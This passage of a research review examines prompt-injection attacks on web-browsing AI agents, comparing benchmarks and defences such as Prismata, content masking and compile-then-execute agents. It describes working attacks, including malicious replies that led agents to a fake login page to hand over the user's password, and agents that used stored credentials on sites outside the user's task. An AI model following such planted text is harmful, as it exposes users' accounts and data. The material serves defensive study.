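The last step distinguishes attacks that failed because the agent never saw the injection from those that failed because the agent saw it but didn't follow it. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-4o, with three attacker goals per application and five runs per goal.

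| Application | Slots the program found | Slot that worked best | Started the attacker's task | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea, a code host | Issue title, description, comment | Comment on an issue | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Postmill, a forum | Post title, body, reply | Reply to a post | 12 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Classifieds, a marketplace | Listing title, description, reply | Reply to a listing | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

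Replies and comments were the best places for injections on all three sites. On the forum, an attacker could use a title or post body only by starting a new post, which other posts quickly pushed down the busy feed, so the agent never saw it. A reply appears on a page the agent was going to read anyway. On the code host, a new issue would be visible, but Syros and colleagues note that it might attract scrutiny, whereas anyone can add a comment.

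WASP's attacker also creates new posts. WASP couldn't have revealed this weakness, because the test takes the agent straight to the post.

The most successful attack on the forum combined third-party-writable content with an attacker-owned website. In a reply, the attacker told the agent that it had to verify its task and linked to a fake login page that the attacker ran. The agent entered the user's name and password there in four of five runs. GPT-4o had been reluctant to hand over the password when the attacker asked for it directly.

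In two other scenarios, a reply or comment on one site contained instructions for the agent to damage the user's account or data on another. The agent started the attack in nine of ten runs and completed it in three. It logged in to the second site with stored credentials, although the user's request did not involve that site.

In the forum tests, GPT-4.1 started the attacker's task in 10 of 15 runs and completed it in all 10. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, completed all nine attacks it started. GPT-4o completed seven of the 12 it started, because it often noticed the problem and went back to the user's request. WASP had found a protective gap between starting and completing attacks, but that gap had disappeared for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B. All three models are now old.

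MUZZLE still gives its attacker several advantages over a real one. The program has access to the user's exact task and the steps the agent took to perform it, while a real attacker has to guess both. It can try several slots and wordings within a run. It also writes the final text directly into the site's database, so no moderator can remove it.

Syros and colleagues also compared their injection texts with WASP's fixed wording over 30 runs each. Theirs succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's in 20%. They chose goals for which their program had already found a working attack, which favours their texts, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

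### From a score to a risk

In terms of the reachability formula given earlier, WASP fixes exposure at 100%, so its 16.7% for o1 is a conditional success rate. Suppose that an attacker plants the same text in a real forum post, and that one in 500 of the agent's tasks on that forum brings the post into its context. The chance that a task ends in a completed attack is then:

0.2% × 16.7% ≈ 0.033%, or about 3 in 10,000 tasks

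If the agent read the post in one task out of 20, the chance would be 0.83%. That is 25 times the risk in the first case, even though the benchmark score is the same.

To replace these invented exposure rates with real ones, someone would have to record how often a particular agent reads that kind of post while doing users' actual tasks. The number of these tasks matters too, because a small risk repeated a million times produces hundreds of victims. The 16.7% may also change outside the test, because WASP's text is the main content of the page, whereas a comment in a long thread appears among other people's comments. In the Cornell Tech experiments, genuine comments seemed to weaken planted ones slightly.

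In one configuration, GPT-4o-mini completed none of WASP's 84 attacks. If the tasks were independent, a true success rate of up to about 3.5% would still be consistent with that result.

### Newer models

*Harness Matters* is the most systematic test of newer models. A harness is the software around the model that reads the page, plans the steps and clicks. The paper adapts EIA's pages and puts the injected text in fixed places, including visible form text, hidden text, screen-reader labels, web addresses and links. An attacker would need to edit the page to use most of these places. The table covers the 158 prompt-injection tasks.

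| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 40.6% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% |
| Browser Use, text only | 35.4% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% |
| Claude Computer Use (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 16.7% |
| Gemini Computer Use (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 14.3% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% |

The figures for the six open-source harnesses are averages over seven models. Attack success rates varied much less between models than between harnesses, and the newer models were no more resistant. Attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 35.9% with GPT-4o, and in 36.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 31.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

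This looks worse than other recent results, but the rates need two corrections before anyone compares them. One concerns the tasks an agent couldn't do. If an agent failed to complete the attack, the researchers asked it to do the same thing openly, with no attack on the page. If it failed again, they dropped the task from the calculation:

success rate = completed attacks ÷ (all tasks − tasks the agent couldn't do anyway)

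Excluding tasks that an agent can't do keeps it from looking secure merely because it is incapable, but also raises the reported attack success rate. Agent-E could do only 61% of the tasks across the whole study, so its overall rate of 20.2% corresponds to completed attacks in about 12% of all tasks. WASP's rates look lower partly because it keeps every task in the denominator.

Some of the benchmark's tasks contain no planted instruction and serve as a baseline. One, for instance, adds a credit card field to a page for choosing university courses, and the attack counts as successful if the agent fills it in. Attacks succeeded against SeeAct in 50.0% of these baseline tasks and 49.4% of the rest, so the planted text made little difference. Much of the measured danger comes from agents filling in whatever a form asks for. An attacker can exploit this on a page they own, but not through a comment,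 because commenters can't add form fields.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) also tested an attacker who controls whole pages. It compared single agents with teams that divide up the work. In one attack, the page first gets the team to reveal its members' roles, then uses those roles to make the agents pass a task in circles until the work stops. The attack did nothing to single agents. It succeeded in an average of 80% of tests on teams running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it and detected it 92% of the time. The testbed exposes the agents to the attacker's pages, so these rates are also conditional on exposure.

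Even these models are no longer the latest. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 resisted every advertisement attack in the ANGLER tests described earlier, but that result doesn't carry over to comments or attacker-owned pages.

Developers run injection tests before a launch and discuss them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the paper introducing WASP, Evtimov and colleagues complained that many of the benchmarks behind these reports weren't public. A published attack success rate of, say, 1% could describe a comment that the model always reads, a hidden instruction on a hostile page, or whole browsing sessions, in some of which the model never read the injected text. Before comparing rates, a reader needs to know where the injection was placed, how many attempts the attacker had and what counted as success. Gray Swan's report at least states its rule for choosing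 where to place injections.

### The case for guaranteed exposure

Researchers have good reasons to put the injected text where the agent is sure to read it. One is that they need fewer runs to observe successful attacks. At the hypothetical rate of 3 completed attacks in 10,000 tasks, a team would need about 30,000 runs to see ten, whereas WASP's 84 tasks produced 14 with the same model. Searching for a place to put the text is also slower, and one successful MUZZLE run took about 15 minutes.

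Fixed slots also make results repeatable. *Harness Matters* ran its whole benchmark three times with two of the models, and the results had an average standard deviation of only 1.7 percentage points. On the live web, search results and forum threads would have changed between runs, making it impossible to tell whether a model had improved or had been given less hostile text.

The strongest reason to test whether a model refuses planted instructions, rather than estimate how often it encounters them, is that developers can't control where attackers post. A model that always refuses a planted instruction is safe from it however often it appears. An estimate of exposure can go out of date within a week, as happened in August when Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations changed.

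Guaranteeing that the agent sees an injection tests the worst case for exposure, but not necessarily for wording. The injected text can still be much less effective than what an attacker could write, as MUZZLE's comparison with WASP's fixed text suggests. Wu, Shah and colleagues found a similar problem inside the agent. When they added a component that checked the agent's work, attacks that didn't target the checker succeeded 23% less often in relative terms. When the attacker targeted the checker as well, attacks succeeded 20% more often than with no checker.

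A benchmark of this kind can rank models fairly if each one reads the same text in the same slot, but it can't rank the slots by risk. Even if EIA's 70% and WASP's 16.7% had measured the same kind of harm, WASP's forum post would be more dangerous than EIA's altered page if agents read the post more than 4.2 times as often, and neither study measured that ratio.

Such a benchmark also cannot rank whole products that read different amounts of the web. An agent that opens three pages per question and one that opens forty could have identical scores on WASP, although the second gives attackers many more chances. An agent that ignores embedded frames gets no credit if the tester writes the advertisement straight into the page. To measure these differences, a test would have to start from the user's request, let the agent choose which pages to open, and record for each run whether the planted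 text reached the model, as the Cornell Tech group did for research agents.

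## Defences that depend on who wrote the text

Planted text does harm only if it reaches the model and the agent then acts on it. A defence can therefore hide strangers' text from the model or limit what the agent may do after reading it. Developers usually have to decide first whose text to distrust, and in existing defences they do this in one of three ways.

- Some assume an honest site operator and distrust everyone else who can write on the page. Prismata, Untrusted Content Masking and agents that write a program before they open the site all do this.
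- Others judge whole sites, through limits on which origins an agent may use, lists of approved domains, and reputation checks.
- The rest ignore authorship. Their developers train the model to resist planted instructions, scan text for such instructions, or compare each proposed action with the user's request.

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) names malicious sites, third-party frames and user reviews as places where an injection can appear, but few defences cover all three.

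### Prismata

Prismata sits between the browser and the agent. Each time the agent looks at a page, Prismata works through four steps:

1. A model that sees only the user's request decides which classes of content the task needs. Cancelling a subscription, for example, needs no reviews, sellers' listings or advertisements, so Prismata can remove all of them.
2. For each button, link and form field, Prismata traces the chain of page elements that contain it, starting from the top of the page. A model reads that chain and the user's request, but nothing else on the page, and decides whether the task needs the control.
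3. A model labels content by its origin, also from the top down. It sees an element and the elements that contain it, but not what is inside it or next to it. When it meets a heading such as "Reviews", or a name in the code such as "review-card", everything inside gets the label for user content unread. Nothing can get a more trusted label than the element that contains it.
4. Ordinary code applies the labels. It removes outsiders' content that the task doesn't need, makes the rest read-only, and rejects any click or typing that the labels don't allow.

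Steps 2 and 3 each give a control a level of permission, and the lower one counts:

permission for a control = min(permission from step 2, permission from step 3)

Suppose Alice's agent is ordering a bow tie, and Eve's review tells it to reset Alice's password. The account-settings button isn't inside the review, so the model in step 2 never reads Eve's text when it judges that button. The model disables the button because ordering a bow tie doesn't require account settings. To influence both decisions, Eve would need a control inside her content, with no heading or name above it that marks the content as hers.

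Villa and colleagues measured how often real pages offer such a place. They took one page from each of 2,832 popular domains in Common Crawl's archive, and an equal number from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. (Their introduction gives the sample as more than 1,500 sites.)

| Untrusted content found | Pieces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90,408 | 100% |
| On the path to an interactive element | 1,086 | 1.2% |
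| On such a path, with no earlier sign that it is untrusted | 94 | 0.10% |
| The same, leaving out links | 15 | 0.017% |

The last row leaves out links because following one shouldn't change anything on a well-built site, and because links to other sites are outside the study's scope. But MUZZLE's most successful forum attack used a link in a reply to reach a fake login page. Language models did the labelling, so the count omits any outsider's text that they mislabelled as the site's own. The shares also describe ordinary content, whereas an attacker can look for a site with a suitable gap and post there.

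Villa and colleagues tested the defence mainly against pop-ups. They ran a GPT-5.4-mini agent on WebArena, a set of mock websites, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked or filled in the planted content.

| Message in the pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | User's task completed without Prismata | User's task completed with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
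| A supposed shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| A false notice that the task is finished | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Average | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

With no attack on the page, the agent completed 29.9% of tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it. Prismata raised the model bill for a set of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, and would have raised it much further if it had not been able to reuse labels from similar pages.

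Pop-ups are easy to handle because hardly any task needs them, so Prismata can delete them. Reviews are harder when the user wants the best-reviewed bow tie, because the agent has to read them. Villa and colleagues also tested Prismata on WASP, in which a forum post or bug report contains the injected instructions. But only one of the 42 attacks succeeded on the unprotected agent, so Prismata had almost nothing to prevent.

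### Untrusted Content Masking

Nikolić and colleagues keep outsiders' text away from the agent even when the task depends on it. Their software replaces each untrusted region with a placeholder labelled with the kind of content it hides, such as a review. The agent can ask a separate, quarantined model about one hidden region at a time. It must specify in advance whether the answer should be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one choice from a list of at most ten.

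This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any model resisting the attack. Even if an attacker uses a review to take complete control of the quarantined model, the agent receives only a value such as "yes" or 4, which can't contain an instruction to visit another site.

The value can still be wrong. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to invite Marko to a project called dotfiles. The agent can't read the project names, so it goes through the projects and asks the quarantined model whether each one is dotfiles. If an attacker uses a project name to trick that model into answering yes, the agent invites Marko to the attacker's project.

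The guarantee also depends on the site owner being honest and on every part of a page that outsiders can write to being labelled correctly. Owners can supply the labels themselves, and 15 to 30 rules per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. If an owner doesn't, a model can infer the labels from a copy of the page with all its text removed. In the study, the model missed about 10% of the kinds of untrusted element on GitLab, 7% on Booking.com and none on Reddit.

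One missed label can matter. WASP's original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so Nikolić and colleagues strengthened them and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17% ± 8 |
| A warning in the prompt | 8% ± 8 |
| Masking, with the attacked region wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% ± 5 |
| Masking, with correct labels | 0% |

The margins of error are too wide to tell the middle two rows apart. With the wrong label, the agent read the planted text directly and had little more protection than a warning gives.

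On ten purpose-built websites, masking didn't reduce the number of tasks agents completed, and it multiplied the cost by 1.05 to 1.84. Masking works less well for questions that need a free-text answer, such as who contributed most to a project. For these, the agent can request text from the quarantined model, but the user must approve it first, so a user who approves everything out of habit would let an injection through.

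### Programs written before the site is open

Piet and colleagues argue that an agent should write a program for the whole task first and then run it, rather than choose its next step while reading a page. They classified 860 WebArena tasks by hand and judged that ordinary code could do 81% of them. The other 19% needed a model to interpret some text along the way, but none needed a new plan.

That estimate assumes every site offers a complete set of functions for programs to call, but the benchmark forum's existing interface supports only 33% of the tasks set there.

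Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent of this kind, called Baya.

1. Before any user makes a request, developers write functions for the site by hand, such as one that searches for products and one that adds an item to the cart.
2. A coding agent turns the user's request into a Python program that calls those functions. It can't see the live site, so it tests the program on invented responses.
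3. A separate process runs the program on the site. If the program fails, the coding agent receives an error message with no website content in it, and can revise the program up to three times.

A review can still change a value in the program or determine which branch runs, but it can't add a step. If the user wants the highest-rated headphones under $200, the program can fetch the products, sort them by rating and add the top one to the cart without a model reading any reviews. Models read website text in only 11 of the 627 runs that Chow and colleagues analysed.

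Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. An ordinary agent completed 55.1% with browser actions alone and 66.7% when it could also use Baya's functions. On GitLab, the only site where Chow and colleagues could also test masking, Baya completed 92.9% of tasks and the masked agent completed 75.3%. No WASP attack succeeded against Baya or the masked agent.

The abstract contrasts Baya's 0% attack success with 16.2% and 25.5% for the ordinary agents. However, the 16.2% and 25.5% figures are averages of how often an injection influenced the agent's behaviour during a task. Completed attacks were much rarer, occurring in only one of the 12 combinations of ordinary agent, model and site, at a rate of 5.6%.

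Baya took 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for the agent with browser actions alone. These figures don't include the work of writing the functions. Chow and colleagues accept that ordinary agents remain preferable for open-ended exploration and for tasks that span many unprepared sites, and much comparison shopping fits that description.

### One element at a time

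Iqbal objects that, with Prismata and masking, a single model still plans using any content that their labels miss. For example, text that an advertising company's script adds to a shop's page counts as the shop's own unless a label or a name in the code shows that it came from someone else.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one page element at a time, so text in one element can't affect the decision on another. It also traces which script created each element, and asks the user before it acts on third-party ones. In a test on 1,091 real pages, he told the model to obey any injected instruction. A conventional planner followed the attack on 73.1% of the pages. INTACT's planner let through 12.8% of attacks, and these could at most trigger a request for the user's consent.

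INTACT also assumes that the site is honest and trusts whatever the site's own server delivers. A shop's server normally delivers customer reviews too, so INTACT would treat a link in a review as the shop's own and could click it without asking. Planning took 83 seconds per task instead of 2.5, and a judge model rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable for the task, compared with 4.9% of the conventional planner's.

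### Limits on whole sites

In December 2025 Google described new limits for agents in Chrome. Each task gets one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also act, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*. Google says the browser can withhold data from outside the readable set, including embedded frames from origins unrelated to the task, so that the model never receives it, as quoted in TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features*.

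A comment on an allowed site has the site's own origin, so the agent still reads it, but the task's lists of allowed origins limit what the comment can achieve. For example, the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet sent the browser to the user's Gmail, and the attack would have failed if the lists had left Gmail out.

The lists don't help when the whole attack happens on one site. Trail of Bits sent a test user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages, and it could send them to the attacker through Instagram's own chat.

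Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list has one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it has two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. Under this rule, the Instagram attack could still use Instagram's chat. Applied literally, the rule would stop the headphones agent from opening a shop's website after it had read a buying guide.

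Lists of approved domains also miss malicious comments on approved sites. They don't reliably stop data from leaving either, since Trail of Bits leaked data through requests to approved domains. Reputation and link checks, such as the one OpenAI runs on links in ChatGPT's answers, assess the address rather than the text strangers have added to the page, so a well-known shop passes however many malicious reviews it carries.

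Chrome also has protections that don't depend on who wrote the text. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but not the page, so planted text is unlikely to influence it directly. *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails* reports that the agent must also get the user's approval before sensitive steps such as purchases.

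### What training adds

Developers also train models to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text. This training doesn't need labels, cooperation from sites or a list of domains, so it can help against injections in a hostile owner's page as well as in a comment. Its effect already shows in Chow and colleagues' WASP runs, described above, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none of the attacks even as an ordinary agent. On the forum, however, injections still influenced it in 25% of runs when it had only browser actions.

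However, training does not guarantee protection, and attackers who adapt their text to a model can often still succeed. Training also targets instructions, so it is less effective against false claims that contain no instructions.

### A malicious review and a fake shop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best-reviewed bow tie on a real shop's site. One review contains an instruction for any agent that reads it to post the user's card number as a reply. Now suppose the user asks an agent to buy a watch, and the agent lands on a copy of a well-known shop's site. The copy contains no instructions to AI, because its owner only needs the agent to fill in the checkout form.

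Nobody has run both attacks against all of these defences. The table shows what should happen, given how each one works.

| Defence | Malicious review on the real shop | Fake shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prismata | Stops it, since buying a bow tie doesn't require a reply | Fails, since the task needs the checkout form |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Stops it if the review has the right label | Fails, since the text belongs to the site's owner |
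| Program written in advance | Stops it, since the program has no step that posts a reply | Stops it as long as nobody has written functions for the fake shop |
| INTACT | Stops it, since the review can't affect the decision on the reply box | Fails, since the form is the site's own |
| Chrome's origin lists | Fail, since the reply stays on the shop's site | Fail if the task's list includes the fake shop |
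| Trail of Bits' rule | Fails, for the same reason | Fails, since the card details go to the only origin involved |
| Approved domains | Fail, since the shop is on the list | Stop it, unless the attacker has taken over an approved domain |
| Reputation and link checks | Fail | Stop it only if they recognise the site as suspicious |
| Check of each action against the request | Probably stops it, since a reply doesn't serve the request | Probably fails, since paying does |
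| Model training | Often stops it, if the order is crude | May help if the model notices the wrong address |
| User's approval before payment | Fails unless it also covers posting | Gives the user a chance to notice the address |

Programs written in advance stop both attacks, but they stop the fake shop only as a list of approved sites would. The agent can't buy from any shop, honest or not, unless developers have written functions for it. That protection would weaken if developers let a model write the functions for new sites. Piet and colleagues warn that text on a page could then corrupt the functions, for example by adding a hidden request to one that is only supposed to fetch reviews.

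Combining defences would cover more. An agent could use masking or Prismata on approved shops and ask the user before it pays anywhere else, but two problems would remain.

These defences do not stop false claims in text that the task needs. For example, an attacker, Eve, could post a review falsely saying that a rival's bow ties fall apart after one evening, without including any instructions to the agent. Prismata leaves the review readable because the user asked about reviews. Under masking, the quarantined model correctly reports that the review describes a defect. Villa and colleagues leave fake reviews to the platforms' moderators, and Chow and colleagues also treat false information as out of scope.

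Masking and programs written in advance could still limit the damage by handling reviews separately. In the LocalGems tests, four fake reviews among 120 redirected most recommendations when a model read the whole page. A program that counted complaints would give those four about 3% of the weight. But if the program ruled out any product with a reported safety fault, one fake review would be enough to exclude a product.

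The second problem is a dishonest site owner. Masking relies on the owner, or on a model reading the page's structure, to mark untrusted text, and the owner of a fake shop has no reason to mark their own. Evidence that the shop is fake has to come from elsewhere, such as its address, its history or a list that someone maintains. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking for a list of trusted domains and heuristic defences, which carry no guarantee, for unknown pages. An honest shop that opened last week and a fake one set up the same day would both be handled with only the heuristic defences.
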